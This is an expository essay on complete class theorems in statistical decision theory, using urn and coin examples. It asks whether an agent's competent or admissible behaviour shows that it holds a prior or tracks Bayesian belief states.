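# Complete class theorems and the inference from competent behaviour to Bayesian structure

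## The question and the terms it needs

Complete class theorems belong to statistical decision theory, which studies inference as a choice with consequences. They connect two standards for judging a decision rule. A rule meets the first if no alternative does better in some possible state of the world without doing worse in another. It meets the second if it has the best average result under a given prior, a probability distribution over the possible states. The theorems give conditions under which every rule that meets the first standard also meets the second for at least one prior. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, proved the first general versions in the 1940s.

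The theorems have since also been used in arguments about what goes on inside capable agents. If a person or a program does well in many unfamiliar environments, it seems to follow that this agent holds beliefs about which environment it is in and revises them as evidence comes in. A fully Bayesian agent does this by starting from a prior, updating it by Bayes' rule, and acting on the result. Complete class theorems appear to prove this inference, since they lead from good performance to a prior. Whether they do depends on what it means to do well and to have a prior.

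### An agent facing two urns

*Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Washington, contains a small example that can illustrate most of the definitions. Urn 1 holds 10 red balls, 20 blue and 70 green. Urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. Someone draws one ball from one of the urns and shows it to the agent, who must guess which urn it came from. The loss for a wrong guess is 10 if the ball came from urn 1 and 6 if it came from urn 2, and the loss for a right guess is 0.

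The *environment class* is the set of possible worlds in which one evaluates an agent's behaviour. Here it has two members, one for each urn. Statisticians call it the parameter space, because each member usually corresponds to one possible value of an unknown parameter. For example, Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, described an inspector who must accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods without knowing what proportion is defective. Each possible proportion is one environment. Wald took the class as given. Anyone who applies a theorem of this kind to an agent must therefore supply the class, and the agent may never have considered it.

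A *policy* is a rule, possibly randomised, for choosing the next action from the history of observations and actions. Statisticians call it a "decision rule" or "decision function". The urn problem has eight policies without randomisation, because the agent can respond to each of three colours in two ways. Wald's version of the theory also covers experiments in several stages, where the experimenter uses each result to decide what to observe next, so his decision functions are close to what AI researchers call policies. They differ in that an agent's actions often change its surroundings, whereas Wald's experimenter chooses what to observe without altering it. The finite theorem still holds when actions have such effects, because it concerns only the expected payoff of each policy in each environment.

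The list of those expected payoffs, one per environment, is the policy's *value vector*. Statisticians use losses instead of payoffs, so their risk function is the same list with the signs reversed. For instance, an agent that guesses urn 1 only when the ball is green is wrong for 30 of the 100 balls in urn 1, an expected loss of 3, and for 20 of the 100 balls in urn 2, an expected loss of 1.2.

| Colours on which the agent guesses urn 1 | Expected loss, ball from urn 1 | Expected loss, ball from urn 2 |
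|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 0 |
| green | 3 | 1.2 |
| blue | 8 | 2.4 |
| red | 9 | 2.4 |
| red, blue | 7 | 4.8 |
| red, green | 2 | 3.6 |
| blue, green | 1 | 3.6 |
| all | 0 | 6 |

One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Guessing urn 1 on blue or green dominates guessing urn 1 on red or green, because the losses are equal if the ball came from urn 2, and the blue-or-green policy loses 1 instead of 2 if it came from urn 1. In Wald's illustration, which has infinitely many environments, an experimenter takes nine normally distributed measurements and must decide whether their true mean is above zero. Deciding by the average dominates deciding by the median, because the average gives a lower risk whenever the true mean is far enough from zero for an error to count, and the same risk otherwise.

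A policy is *admissible* if no available policy dominates it; economists would call it Pareto optimal across environments. Four policies in the table are admissible: the ones that guess urn 1 on no colour, on green only, on blue or green, and on every colour. Rougier (2015), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, remarks that nobody would want to use a dominated policy when the one that dominates it is available. He assumes in a footnote that the two take about the same amount of computation. This assumption matters little to a statistician, but it may determine which policy is better for a program with little memory or time.

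Admissibility and competence are different properties, and a policy can have either without the other. Guessing urn 2 whatever the colour is admissible, because no other policy has a loss of zero when the ball came from urn 2, but it is as bad as possible when the ball came from urn 1. Guessing urn 1 on red or green is inadmissible, but its expected loss is never more than 3.6. Rougier also warns that an admissible rule need not dominate an inadmissible one. Switching from the red-or-green policy to "always urn 2" would replace an inadmissible policy with an admissible one, but might raise the expected loss from 2 to 10. So an observer who has seen an agent do well in many environments has not yet established the theorem's premise, which is that no available policy does better than the agent in one environment without doing worse in another.

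A *prior* assigns a probability to each environment, and a policy is *Bayes-optimal* for that prior if it has the highest expected payoff under those probabilities. If the two urns are equally likely, the four admissible policies have average losses of 5, 2.1, 2.3 and 3, in the order of the table. Guessing urn 1 only on green has the lowest average loss, so it is Bayes-optimal for the even prior, which is called a *supporting prior* for that policy. A prior has *full support* if it gives every environment a positive probability.

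### The finite theorem

If there are finitely many environments, observations and actions, and the agent may randomise, a policy is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for some full-support prior. Rougier states the result in this form as "Wald's Complete Class Theorem". The proof is a geometric argument about value vectors.

The condition of full support matters because a prior that gives urn 1 no weight also gives no weight to losses in urn 1, so two policies that tie in urn 2 have the same expected loss under it. If two policies tie for best in urn 2, one can be Bayes-optimal for such a prior even though the other dominates it, which is why the Washington notes caution that not every Bayes rule is admissible. Demski's essay *Complete Class* (2018), which presents the theorem as a foundation for Bayesian decision theory, calls full-support priors "non-dogmatic".

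Complete class theorems take their name from the *complete class*, a set of policies such that every policy outside it is dominated by one inside. The set of all policies is trivially complete, as Demski's essay points out, so the aim is to find small complete classes. Wald credited the concept and the first result about it to the statistician Erich Lehmann, who had worked out the smallest complete class for one kind of hypothesis test. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947), Wald then showed under weak conditions that for any procedure that is not a Bayes solution, some Bayes solution does at least as well at every value of the unknown parameter. His 1950 book extended the theory to experiments whose design is part of the decision, and Wald and Wolfowitz's *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (1951) covered the case of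 finitely many distributions and decisions.

Wald did not read these results as evidence that good experimenters have priors. He wrote in 1950 that in many statistical problems one cannot postulate that a prior exists, and that where one can, the experimenter usually does not know it. He discussed Bayes solutions mainly because they help characterise complete classes. He also modelled the decision problem as a game between the experimenter and Nature, in which a prior is a randomised strategy and belongs to Nature rather than the experimenter.

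### Three meanings of "Bayesian structure"

An agent that guesses urn 2 whatever colour it sees has an admissible policy, so the theorem guarantees a supporting prior. One such prior gives urn 1 a probability of 10 percent. Under that prior, the policy has an average loss of 1, compared with 1.38 for the next-best policy, which guesses urn 1 on green.

Two quite different agents could have this policy. One starts with a 10 percent belief in urn 1, sees a green ball, and raises the belief to 28 percent. It still guesses urn 2, because with these losses urn 1 is the better guess only when the belief is above 37.5 percent. The other agent never looks at the ball and always guesses urn 2. Their value vectors are identical, and the theorem applies equally to both. "Bayesian structure" can mean at least three things, and the two agents help to distinguish them.

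The weakest is an *as-if prior*, which an agent has when its behaviour is optimal under some prior. This describes only the agent's policy, and it is true of both agents.

A stronger claim is that the prior is *recoverable*, meaning that an observer could compute it from the agent's behaviour. This requires the behaviour to rule out all other priors. Here it does not, since a 5 percent probability for urn 1 supports the same policy as a 10 percent probability. The observer learns only that the supporting prior lies in some range, and watching the agent guess a thousand times in the same problem would not narrow that range. Even a unique supporting prior would only describe the policy, so it would fit the agent with its eyes shut as well as it fits the other agent.

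The strongest claim is that something inside the agent tracks its *belief state*, the posterior distribution over environments, or over hidden states of one environment, given the history so far. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, observes that the classical results of control theory are constructive, meaning they show that an optimal controller *can* base its actions on belief states, but not that it has to.

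The gap remains even for an agent that uses its evidence well. An ideal Bayesian with an even prior assigns urn 1 a probability of 20 percent after a red ball, 33 percent after a blue one and 78 percent after a green one. The best policy for that prior treats red and blue alike. To follow it, an agent only has to register whether the ball is green, which takes one bit. It doesn't need different internal states for 20 and 33 percent. Nayebi makes the general point that no representation theorem can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test.

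The finite theorem by itself therefore yields only an as-if prior. Inferring a recoverable prior or an internal belief state requires further premises, perhaps about the range of tasks, the agent's resources or the process that produced the agent.

### Behaviour and architecture

Researchers in agent foundations, a field that tries to give precise theories of what agents are, want such premises for their own reasons. According to *Agent structure problem*, a page by one group in the field, Scott Garrabrant asked in a short 2019 post whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. John Wentworth later popularised a version of the question and offered a bounty for progress. He also gave the name *selection theorem* to results about which kinds of agent come through a selection process, such as evolution or the training of a neural network. In *Towards a formalization of the agent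 structure problem* (2024), Altair describes the idea as a filter that keeps only the systems in a class that behave like agents, and asks whether those systems are also built like agents. The answer can hardly be yes without qualification, so he asks under which conditions it is yes.

A companion page, *Behavior versus structure*, explains why inferring structure from behaviour takes more than a definition. Mathematically, behaviour is a function, a set of input-output pairs that doesn't specify how the outputs are produced. The expressions *x* + *x* and 2*x* define the same function by different operations. Quicksort and bubblesort return the same sorted list by different steps, and every computable function can be implemented by infinitely many algorithms. Running time is a property of an algorithm rather than of the function it computes, and the same is presumably true of containing a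 posterior.

The same page gives a practical motive for asking about internal structure. An AI system's good behaviour on tested inputs need not extend to others, whereas its internal structure determines what it does everywhere. Similarly, an as-if prior covers only the environments that the observer put into the class, so it supports no prediction about an environment outside it. Two agents with the same policy on the class can act differently at the first step outside it. If an agent really did carry a broad prior and update it, an observer who knew the prior could predict something about its behaviour in new cases. The strongest reading is therefore the useful one for anyone worried about untested situations, but it is also the one the finite theorem supports least.

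The finite theorem can be read as a selection theorem in which admissibility is the filter and every decision rule that passes has a supporting prior. Having such a prior is a property of the rule's behaviour, whereas Garrabrant's question was about internal structure.

### Fixed and adaptive competence

The number of environments in which an agent succeeds is a poor guide to whether success requires beliefs, even though the hunch that it does depends largely on there being many environments. Suppose that Wald's inspector prefers to accept any lot with fewer than 5 percent defectives, and that every lot in the environment class has fewer than that. Even if the class contains a thousand different proportions of defectives, an inspector who accepts every lot unseen makes the best choice in all of them. This inspector has fixed competence, meaning that one course of action happens to suit every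 environment in the class.

Nayebi finds the same phenomenon when an agent bets on how often an action will lead to a given result over a number of attempts. When the bet covers a single attempt, the agent can do well without an accurate model of the environment, but it needs a more accurate model as the number of attempts grows. He connects this with a familiar weakness of the Good Regulator Theorem, a 1970 result by Conant and Ashby that people often cite for the claim that every good controller must model what it controls. A constant policy can be enough for immediate control but fail when a task requires coordination over several steps.

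If the inspector's class also includes lots with 10 or 20 percent defectives, neither "accept all" nor "reject all" does well across it, so an inspector who does well must base the decision on the sample. An observer can infer something about an agent from adaptive competence of this kind, where the agent ends up doing what suits the particular environment it faces. If the right action depends on something the agent saw earlier and can no longer see, the agent must retain some trace of it.

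A person can keep the information needed for a Bayesian calculation without doing one. An inspector might examine twenty items from a lot, count the defective ones, and reject the lot if the count exceeds a limit printed on a card. A statistician with a prior could compute a posterior from that count, but the inspector has no prior and computes no probabilities. If anyone did a Bayesian calculation, it was the person who chose the limit.

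## Two environments and one observation: reading a prior off a policy

A coin lands heads with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and with probability 0.2 in environment 2. The agent sees one flip, guesses which environment it is in, and receives a payoff of 1 if the guess is right. The agent has four deterministic policies. "Always 1" and "always 2" ignore the flip, "follow" guesses 1 after heads and 2 after tails, and "oppose" does the reverse. The problem is small enough that we can find every supporting prior for each policy.

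| Policy | Value in environment 1 | Value in environment 2 | Supporting priors (probability of environment 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 to 1 |
| always 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| follow | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| oppose | 0.2 | 0.2 | none |
| even mixture of always 1 and follow | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 only |
| even mixture of always 1 and always 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |

The last column comes from comparing averages. If the prior probability of environment 1 is *p*, then "always 1" earns *p* on average, "always 2" earns 1 − *p*, "follow" earns 0.8 and "oppose" earns 0.2. "Follow" is therefore best when *p* is from 0.2 to 0.8. A mixture earns a weighted average of what its components earn, so it can be best only when both components are. "Always 1" and "follow" tie for best only at *p* = 0.8. "Always 1" and "always 2" tie only at *p* = 0.5, where "follow" beats both.

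On a graph with one axis for each environment, the four deterministic policies are the corners of a parallelogram, and randomised policies fill the rest of it. The admissible policies lie on the two upper-right edges, which run from (0, 1) to (0.8, 0.8) and from (0.8, 0.8) to (1, 0).

### The separating line and its normal

The easy direction of the finite theorem is that no policy dominates one that is Bayes-optimal for a full-support prior. A dominating policy would do at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Since the prior gives every environment positive weight, that policy would have a higher average under the prior, which contradicts Bayes-optimality.

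The argument for the other direction is geometric. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026), *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models* (Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, 2021) and *Complete Class* (Demski) all give versions of it. The version below uses payoffs instead of losses.

1. Let *V* be the set of all value vectors that the agent can achieve. Randomising between two policies reaches any point on the line between their vectors, so *V* is convex. (Without randomisation *V* may have gaps, and the argument can fail.)
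2. Take an admissible policy with value vector *v*\*, and let *Q* be the set of vectors that are higher than *v*\* in every environment. *Q* is also convex, and it contains no point of *V*, because a policy there would dominate the admissible one.
3. Some hyperplane separates any two disjoint convex sets. In two dimensions it is a line. So there are weights π₁, …, πₖ, not all zero, and a constant *c*, such that the weighted sum of payoffs is at most *c* for every vector in *V* and at least *c* for every vector in *Q*.
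4. No weight is negative. *Q* extends upwards without limit in every environment, so if πⱼ were negative, raising the payoff in environment *j* far enough would push the weighted sum below *c*.
5. The weighted sum for *v*\* is exactly *c*. It is at most *c* because *v*\* belongs to *V*, and at least *c* because points of *Q* lie arbitrarily close to *v*\*. No available policy therefore has a higher weighted sum.
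6. Dividing the weights by their total makes them add up to 1. They now form a prior, and the admissible policy is Bayes-optimal for it.

The weights form the hyperplane's normal vector, which is perpendicular to it. Along the edge from "follow" to "always 1", an agent gains 0.2 in environment 1 for every 0.8 it gives up in environment 2. The vector perpendicular to that edge is (0.8, 0.2), so the prior puts 0.8 on environment 1. The line along the edge is the only separating line for a policy in the middle of it, such as the one with values (0.9, 0.4). At the corner (0.8, 0.8), the separating line can lie along either edge or at any angle between them, so its normal can range from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8).

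The prior that comes out of the proof is an exchange rate between payoffs in different environments. No step requires the agent to be uncertain about anything. *Complete Class* makes this point by replacing the environments with people and the policies with collective decisions. The same hyperplane then gives a weight for each person's interests, much as in a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that people use to defend utilitarianism. Demski takes the parallel as a clue to how groups can act like single agents, but warns that two things need not be the same just because both can be derived from Pareto arguments. The parallel is a problem for anyone who wants to infer beliefs, because a person's weight in a coalition is not a probability, but the geometry is the same for both.

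A commenter on the essay raised a related objection. Nash bargaining, a procedure that picks the outcome with the highest product of the parties' gains, always reaches a Pareto-optimal outcome. One can afterwards find weights for which that outcome maximises the weighted sum of the gains, but those weights played no part in generating it. The commenter added that this also counts against Bayesianism, and Demski basically agreed. In the coin problem, an agent that maximises the product of its two payoffs will follow the flip, and so will an agent that maximises its worst-case payoff. Neither agent uses a prior, but any prior from 0.2 to 0.8 rationalises what they do.

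### How much of the prior a policy reveals

As with the urns, an observer who knows only that the agent follows the flip can infer just a range for its supporting prior. But if the observer finds that the agent guesses 1 after heads and tosses a fair coin to choose its guess after tails, the observer can conclude that the supporting prior is exactly 0.8. The inference is exact because, with that prior, tails lowers the probability of environment 1 to 0.5, the only value at which the agent has no reason to prefer either guess. It also assumes that the agent randomises deliberately. If the agent meant to follow the flip and the toss after tails were a malfunction, the conclusion would be wrong.

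To see which policies reveal a lot about the prior, we can plot the highest average payoff that any policy can reach for each prior. In the coin problem this graph falls from 1 to 0.8 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.2, stays flat until *p* = 0.8, and rises to 1 again. Each policy's own average payoff is a straight line, and its supporting priors are the points where that line touches the graph. The line for "follow" coincides with the whole flat stretch, while the line for the mixture with values (0.9, 0.4) touches only the kink at 0.8. *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) proves the general result for losses, which is that an action is Bayes-optimal for a distribution exactly when its list of losses is a supergradient there. This means that the list gives the slope of a flat surface that touches the graph of lowest expected losses at that point and never dips below it. A policy that is optimal along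 a straight stretch of the graph is therefore compatible with many priors. At a kink, many policies are optimal for the same prior.

A prior also contains information that a single choice never reveals. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi treat a prior as a ranking of all policies by their average results. Priors of 0.3 and 0.7 both rank "follow" first, but the first prior ranks "always 2" above "always 1" and the second does the opposite. Someone who sees only the agent's chosen policy learns only which policy ranks first.

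This matters because Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi want to combine the advice of several experts without ending up with a dominated policy. Averaging the policies themselves can fail. If one expert always guesses 1 and another always guesses 2, choosing between them at random earns 0.5 in either environment, while following the flip would earn 0.8. They show that a consistent way of combining experts must average their priors instead, using suitable weights and perhaps giving priority to some experts. With priors of 0.9 and 0.1 and equal weights, the average is 0.5, which supports "follow".

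The method requires a prior for each expert, but an expert's behaviour may not determine one. Suppose one expert follows the flip and the other always guesses 1. The first could have any prior from 0.2 to 0.8 and the second any from 0.8 to 1, so the average of the two could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. The combined advice is to follow the flip if that average is below 0.8 and to ignore it if the average is above 0.8.

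### Agents that ignore the flip

As with the urns, admissibility does not distinguish agents that learn from agents that don't. "Always 1" is admissible, just as "follow" is, because any policy that sometimes guesses 2 is sometimes wrong in environment 1.

An agent that obviously uses its evidence can even be inadmissible. Suppose an agent follows the flip but mistakenly gives the opposite guess one time in ten. It earns 0.74 in both environments, where "follow" earns 0.8, so "follow" dominates it. Its policy is therefore not optimal under any prior, and the finite theorem implies nothing about it.

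An agent's level of performance is more informative here than its admissibility. Suppose an agent guesses 1 with probability *h* after heads and probability *t* after tails. Its value is 0.8*h* + 0.2*t* in environment 1 and 0.2(1 − *h*) + 0.8(1 − *t*) in environment 2, so the two values add up to 1 + 0.6(*h* − *t*). If the agent ignores the flip, *h* equals *t* and the sum is exactly 1. The agent that slips has a total of 1.48, so *h* − *t* must be 0.8. An observer who measured an agent's success in both environments could work out how strongly its guess depends on the flip, without assuming that it is optimal in any sense.

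We can infer from the agent's competence that information gets from the coin to the guess. This tells us something about how the agent works, but only a little, since a switch that lights one lamp for heads and another for tails would also meet this condition.

### Moving chance into the environments

So far the observer has known that heads is more likely in environment 1. *Complete Class* drops this assumption, because an argument for using probabilities should not start by giving the agent some. Instead, Demski describes each environment so fully that it determines what the agent will see. The coin problem then has four environments instead of two: environment 1 with heads, environment 1 with tails, environment 2 with heads, and environment 2 with tails. Demski notes that this version can still express everything the original could, since a prior over the four can make heads go with environment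 1 as often as one likes.

The theorem's premise becomes much weaker, however. In the order just given, the payoffs for "follow" are (1, 0, 0, 1), and for "oppose" they are (0, 1, 1, 0), so neither dominates the other. More generally, an agent that guesses 1 with probability *h* after heads and *t* after tails has payoffs (*h*, *t*, 1 − *h*, 1 − *t*). These always add up to 2, so a policy that does better than another in one environment must do worse in some other. Every policy is now admissible, and all of them are optimal under the prior that gives each of the four environments a probability of a quarter.

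"Oppose" was a bad policy in the original problem because the observer had built the connection between heads and environment 1 into the class. Without that connection, the agent that opposes the flip looks like one that expects heads to go with environment 2. Whether a theorem of this kind can show that a policy is bad depends on how much the observer assumes about the environments.

The proof uses probability in two other places before any prior appears. The value vectors are expectations, and *V* is convex only because the agent can randomise with definite probabilities. Demski sketches a way to avoid both uses. It starts with a bare preference ordering within each environment and applies the von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms, conditions under which preferences over gambles amount to maximising expected utility. It then treats the agent's coin tosses as part of the world, splitting each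 environment according to how they land. The independence axiom, the most disputed of the conditions, then follows from admissibility. Demski also hopes to drop the continuity axiom, which would mean allowing some utilities to be infinite. This is a plan for a proof, and Demski describes the full write-up as still in progress.

Demski thinks the effort is worthwhile because a complete class argument gives an irrational agent a policy that is better by the agent's own standards. A Dutch book argument shows that bets could exploit someone with inconsistent beliefs, but those bets may never take place. In the two-environment example, someone who guesses at random would earn 0.8 instead of 0.5 by following the flip. The advice to follow it is hard to refuse, and it doesn't depend on whether the person has beliefs.

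### Longer histories

Suppose an agent takes many steps, and its policy as a whole is Bayes-optimal for a prior. What must the agent do halfway through?

Rougier proves the one-step case under the name "Bayes Rule Theorem". If a policy is best on average under the prior, then after each observation of positive probability it must choose an action that is best on average under the posterior. With an even prior in the coin problem, the probability of environment 1 is 0.8 after heads and 0.2 after tails, so the agent has to follow the flip.

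The same holds at every history that the prior and the policy together give positive probability. Suppose that at one such history the agent could continue in a way that has a higher expected payoff under the posterior. Switching to that continuation there, and changing nothing else, would raise the average payoff under the prior by the improvement multiplied by the probability of reaching the history, so the original policy was not Bayes-optimal. The agent's own past choices cancel in Bayes' rule because the policy gives them the same probability in every environment, given what the agent had seen. The argument assumes that the altered policy is available, which may be false for an agent that cannot remember enough to recognise the history.

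If a history has probability zero, changing the policy there does not change the average, so optimality does not constrain what the policy does there. The prior can exclude a history by giving no weight to the environments in which it occurs. The policy can also exclude a history by never taking the actions that lead to it, even if the prior has full support. Suppose the agent may guess at once, or give up 0.05 of its reward to see the flip first. With a prior of 0.9 on environment 1, guessing 1 at once earns 0.9 on average, while looking first and following the flip earns 0.75, and the Bayes-optimal agent does not look. What it would do after looking does not affect its value vector, so a policy of "guess 1 at once, but oppose the flip if you ever see it" is equally optimal and admissible. An experimenter who showed this agent the flip without the deduction could not use the theorem to predict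 its guess.

A single prior has to fit all the histories that do count. This follows only if an observer judges the policy as a whole rather than one decision at a time. Polson and Zantedeschi point out that a rule can be admissible at every sample size yet Bayes-optimal for a different prior at each.

Suppose an agent guesses the environment after one flip, sees a second flip of the same coin, and guesses again. It always guesses 1 in the first round and 2 in the second. Each guess is admissible on its own, but the first requires a prior of at least 0.8 on environment 1, and the second requires a prior of at most 1/17, or about 0.06, because even two heads in a row must leave environment 2 at least as likely. The agent's total payoff is 1 in either environment, whereas following the first flip in both rounds would average 1.6. The policy is therefore dominated, although an observer who scored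 each round separately would find nothing wrong with it.

Conversely, an agent can revise its predictions in an orderly way and still have no supporting prior. Polson and Zantedeschi discuss a forecaster who predicts the next flip from the observed frequency of heads. If each forecast is treated as the true probability of heads, the next forecast will on average equal the present one, as is true of a Bayesian's forecasts under the Bayesian's own prior. But after seeing only heads, the forecaster gives tails a probability of zero. Under logarithmic scoring, the penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero, so the forecaster's expected loss is infinite for every coin that can land either way. Adding half a head and half a tail to the record before taking the frequency keeps the loss finite, so the adjusted rule dominates the simpler one for all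 such coins. The adjusted forecasts are those of a Bayesian with a particular prior over the coin's bias.

### Priors that rule environments out

Step 4 of the hyperplane proof showed that no weight is negative, but some weights could still be zero. This possibility caused some confusion over Demski's essay, which originally claimed that every admissible policy is Bayes-optimal for a full-support prior.

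In the comments on *Complete Class*, a reader described a game in which the agent states a probability for heads and its loss is the squared error. If it says 0, its loss is 0 when the coin lands tails and 1 when it lands heads. This policy is admissible, since every other answer has a positive loss after tails. But it is optimal only under a prior that gives heads probability zero, because an agent with any higher prior probability of heads would do better by stating that probability. Geometrically, the frontier is a curve that ends parallel to one of the axes, so the normal at that end has a zero component. Demski accepted the correction. He had assumed "less than", but the separating hyperplane guarantees only "at most".

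The revised version of the essay states that a policy is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for some prior. But a Bayes-optimal policy can be inadmissible, because of the ties mentioned earlier. If the coin always lands heads in environment 1 and still lands heads with probability 0.2 in environment 2, "always 1" has the values (1, 0) and "follow" has (1, 0.8). Under a prior that gives environment 1 probability 1, both policies earn 1 on average, so "always 1" is Bayes-optimal. It is inadmissible because "follow" does equally well in environment 1 and better in environment 2. Polson and Zantedeschi prove that a policy that is optimal for a prior with full support is admissible. They prove separately that an admissible policy is optimal for some prior, which may give some environments zero probability.

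The equivalence with full-support priors does hold in the fully finite case. In a footnote to the proof, however, Rougier infers that every component of a supporting normal must be positive, which does not follow. In the original coin problem, the vertical line through (1, 0) touches the achievable set at "always 1", and its normal puts no weight on environment 2. The theorem still holds because the same policy has other supporting priors, such as 0.9.

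We can use linear programming to show that, in a fully finite problem, every admissible policy is optimal under some full-support prior. If a policy is admissible, then among all policies that do at least as well in every environment, the largest total gain over it is zero. Finding that largest gain is a linear programme, so by duality we can replace each requirement to do at least as well in environment *j* with a bonus λⱼ ≥ 0 per unit of payoff there, while keeping the maximum at zero. The admissible policy therefore maximises a weighted sum of payoffs in which environment *j* has weight 1 + λⱼ. Every weight is at least 1, so dividing the weights by their total gives a full-support prior.

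Demski suspected that the original claim would hold if the set of actions were finite. It does if the set of observations is finite too, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose that instead of a flip the agent sees a reading on a continuous scale, normally distributed around 1 in environment 1 and around −1 in environment 2. A low enough reading is overwhelming evidence for environment 2, so an agent whose prior gives environment 2 any weight should sometimes guess 2. "Always 1" is still admissible, because every policy that sometimes guesses 2 makes mistakes in environment 1. But the only prior that supports "Always 1" gives environment 2 no weight, even though there are only two environments and two possible guesses.

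### Beliefs and stakes

All the priors so far depend on the payoff being 1 in both environments. Suppose instead that a correct guess pays *w* in environment 1 and still pays 1 in environment 2. After heads, guessing 1 is worth 0.8*pw* and guessing 2 is worth 0.2(1 − *p*), before dividing both by the probability of heads. After tails the figures are 0.2*pw* and 0.8(1 − *p*). Following the flip is therefore optimal when

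1/4 ≤ *w* × *p*/(1 − *p*) ≤ 4.

Only the product of *w* and the prior odds appears in this condition. The agent that guesses 1 after heads and tosses a coin after tails has a product of exactly 4. That fits a prior of 0.8 with equal payoffs, a prior of 0.5 if success in environment 1 is worth four times as much, and a prior of 0.2 if it is worth sixteen times as much. Agents with these three combinations behave alike after every flip. Offering the agent many different bets could also determine the product more precisely for other policies, but would not separate *w* from the prior odds.

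An experimenter who sets the prizes may still not know *w*, because *w* measures what a prize is worth to the agent, and this may differ between environments even if the prize does not. An umbrella, for example, is worth more if it rains. Economists and philosophers call this state-dependent utility. It can affect money too, and a well-known example involves currencies. Suppose that a dollar buys four times as many euros in environment 1 as in environment 2, and that the agent cares only about euros. If it thinks the environments equally likely and is paid in dollars, it will behave like an agent that cares only about dollars and gives environment 1 a prior of 0.8. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2011), in *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions*, take up this problem for statistical decision theory as a whole. They observe that statisticians usually treat losses as numbers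 without units, and examine how the choice of units affects the ranking of decisions by Bayesian principles, by worst cases or by admissibility.

In the coin problem, the choice of units cannot make an admissible policy inadmissible. Multiplying every payoff in environment 1 by the same positive number stretches the parallelogram along one axis but preserves dominance, so the premise of the finite theorem still holds. The stretching does change the angle of the frontier, so the prior that the observer reads from the normal vector depends on the units.

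Leonard Savage's 1954 derivation of probabilities from preferences, the best-known result of its kind, has the same weakness, because its probabilities are unique only if we assume that each consequence has the same value in every state. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a philosophical draft on such theorems, adds that some representations can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. On a realist view of belief, the agents with priors of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 believe different things, even though no record of their guesses will show the difference.

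An agent can update without a separate prior. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, drop Savage's axiom about ranking events by likelihood, which leaves a theory with no probabilities given in advance, and find that Bayesian updating on new information is still possible. In the coin problem, an agent could store the product of its stakes and odds as a single number, multiply it by 4 after heads, divide it by 4 after tails, and guess 1 whenever the result is above 1. If the number starts at 1, the agent will follow the flip. It applies the likelihood ratio as Bayes' rule requires, but it stores no probability of being in environment 1, and an observer could not compute one from the number without knowing the agent's stakes.

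## An agent that is only nearly optimal

An agent that follows the flip but makes a mistake one time in ten has no supporting prior. People, animals and programs all make such mistakes. If small mistakes removed every connection between behaviour and priors, complete class theorems would apply to almost no real agents.

### Allowing a margin

We can repair the theorem by counting only improvements of at least a fixed size. For a positive number ε, one policy *ε-dominates* another if it does better by at least ε in every environment. "Follow" earns 0.8 in both environments and the slipping agent earns 0.74, so "follow" ε-dominates it for every ε up to 0.06. A policy is *ε-Bayes* for a prior if its average payoff under that prior is within ε of the highest that any available policy reaches. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) defines both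 terms using losses rather than payoffs.

If there are finitely many environments and the agent may randomise, every policy that is not ε-dominated is ε-Bayes for some prior. The proof changes one step of the hyperplane argument. Let *v* be the policy's value vector, and let *Q* be the set of vectors that exceed *v* by more than ε in every environment. No achievable vector lies in *Q*, because a policy with that value vector would ε-dominate the original. A hyperplane therefore separates the achievable vectors from *Q*, and its normal again gives a prior. Under that prior, no achievable vector has a higher average than any vector in *Q*. Adding ε to every entry of *v* gives a vector whose average is the original policy's average plus ε, and *Q* contains vectors arbitrarily close to it. So no policy beats the original by more than ε on average.

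Conversely, a policy that does better by more than ε in every environment also does better by more than ε on average, whatever the prior. The smallest ε for which an agent is ε-Bayes for some prior is therefore the largest improvement that another policy offers in all environments at once. (Duanmu and Roy prove the converse for infinite classes too, where the step from dominance to a prior is the harder one.)

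For the slipping agent this smallest ε is 0.06. The agent is within 0.06 of optimal under any prior from 0.2 to 0.8, the same range that supports "follow". An observer who tolerates larger errors must allow more priors. At ε = 0.16 the range is 0.1 to 0.9, and at ε = 0.26 it includes every prior.

The premise of this theorem is weak, because a policy violates it only if another policy improves on it in *every* environment. In the earlier example of a coin that always lands heads in environment 1, "always 1" has the values (1, 0) and "follow" has (1, 0.8). No policy can get more than 1 in environment 1, so none ε-dominates "always 1" for any positive ε, even though "always 1" gives up 0.8 in environment 2 for no benefit. In a class of a thousand environments, an agent could waste most of its payoff in 999 of them and still meet the premise, as long as it could not do better in the last one.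 The prior that the theorem supplies may put all its weight on that one environment.

To rule out such waste, an observer has to know something about the prior's weights. If a policy is ε-Bayes for a prior that gives an environment the weight *q*, then no policy that does at least as well everywhere else can beat it by more than ε/*q* in that environment. With ε at 0.02 and *q* at 0.5, the bound is 0.04. With *q* at 0.01, the bound is 2, which is no constraint when all payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

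### Nine flips and a majority vote

Now let the agent see nine flips of the coin and guess environment 1 if at least five land heads. In environment 1, this majority rule fails when four or fewer land heads, which happens with probability about 0.0196. By symmetry, the error probability in environment 2 is the same.

After a vote of five to four, all the flips but one cancel out, so the odds of environment 1 change by a factor of 4, just as they do after a single flip. The majority rule is therefore exactly optimal only if the prior odds lie between 1/4 and 4, which means a prior from 0.2 to 0.8, the same range as for a single flip.

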